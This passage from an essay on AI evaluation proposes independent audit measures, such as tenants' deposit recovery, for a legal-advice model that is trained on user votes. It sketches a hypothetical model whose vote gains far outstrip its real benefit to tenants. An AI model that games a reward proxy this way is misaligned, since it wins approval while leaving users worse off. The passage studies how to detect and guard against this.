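For that reason, a developer also needs outcomes that it never uses as rewards. Klein and colleagues recommended something similar for schools, including periodic audit tests and separate measures for judging pupils and schools. To judge schools, outsiders would test samples of pupils.

For legal advice, a suitable audit measure might be the share of tenants who recover their deposits. Suppose a randomised comparison shows that a new model raises votes by 0.30 standard deviations over the old one, and recovered deposits by 0.05. The gap between those gains would resemble the one in the Texas reading scores, but some of it could come from measurement noise. If the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.5, an observed gain of 0.05 corresponds to a true gain of 0.05 / √0.5, or about 0.07.

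Detecting a small harm would require a large trial. If 70% of tenants recover their deposits with the old model and 65% with the new one, a researcher needs about 1,400 tenants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Votes are much cheaper to collect, so developers will probably keep using them for everyday decisions and check outcomes only occasionally.

An audit measure is of little use if nobody acts on it, but acting on it gives people a reason to raise the score. A developer who tests 30 versions and releases the one with the best audit result is optimising for the audit. A developer who uses the audit only to block releases that leave users worse off is optimising for it much less. Changing the details of the audit regularly also helps. Koretz quotes the testing expert Audrey Qualls, who said that real gains should hold up when pupils face "unfamiliar particulars".

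The housing charity could run such an audit without involving the developer. Its advisers could check a fresh sample of cases every few months and tell the developer whether tenants were doing better or worse. If the developer needed examples to fix the model, the charity could share some of the failed cases and keep the rest for later tests.
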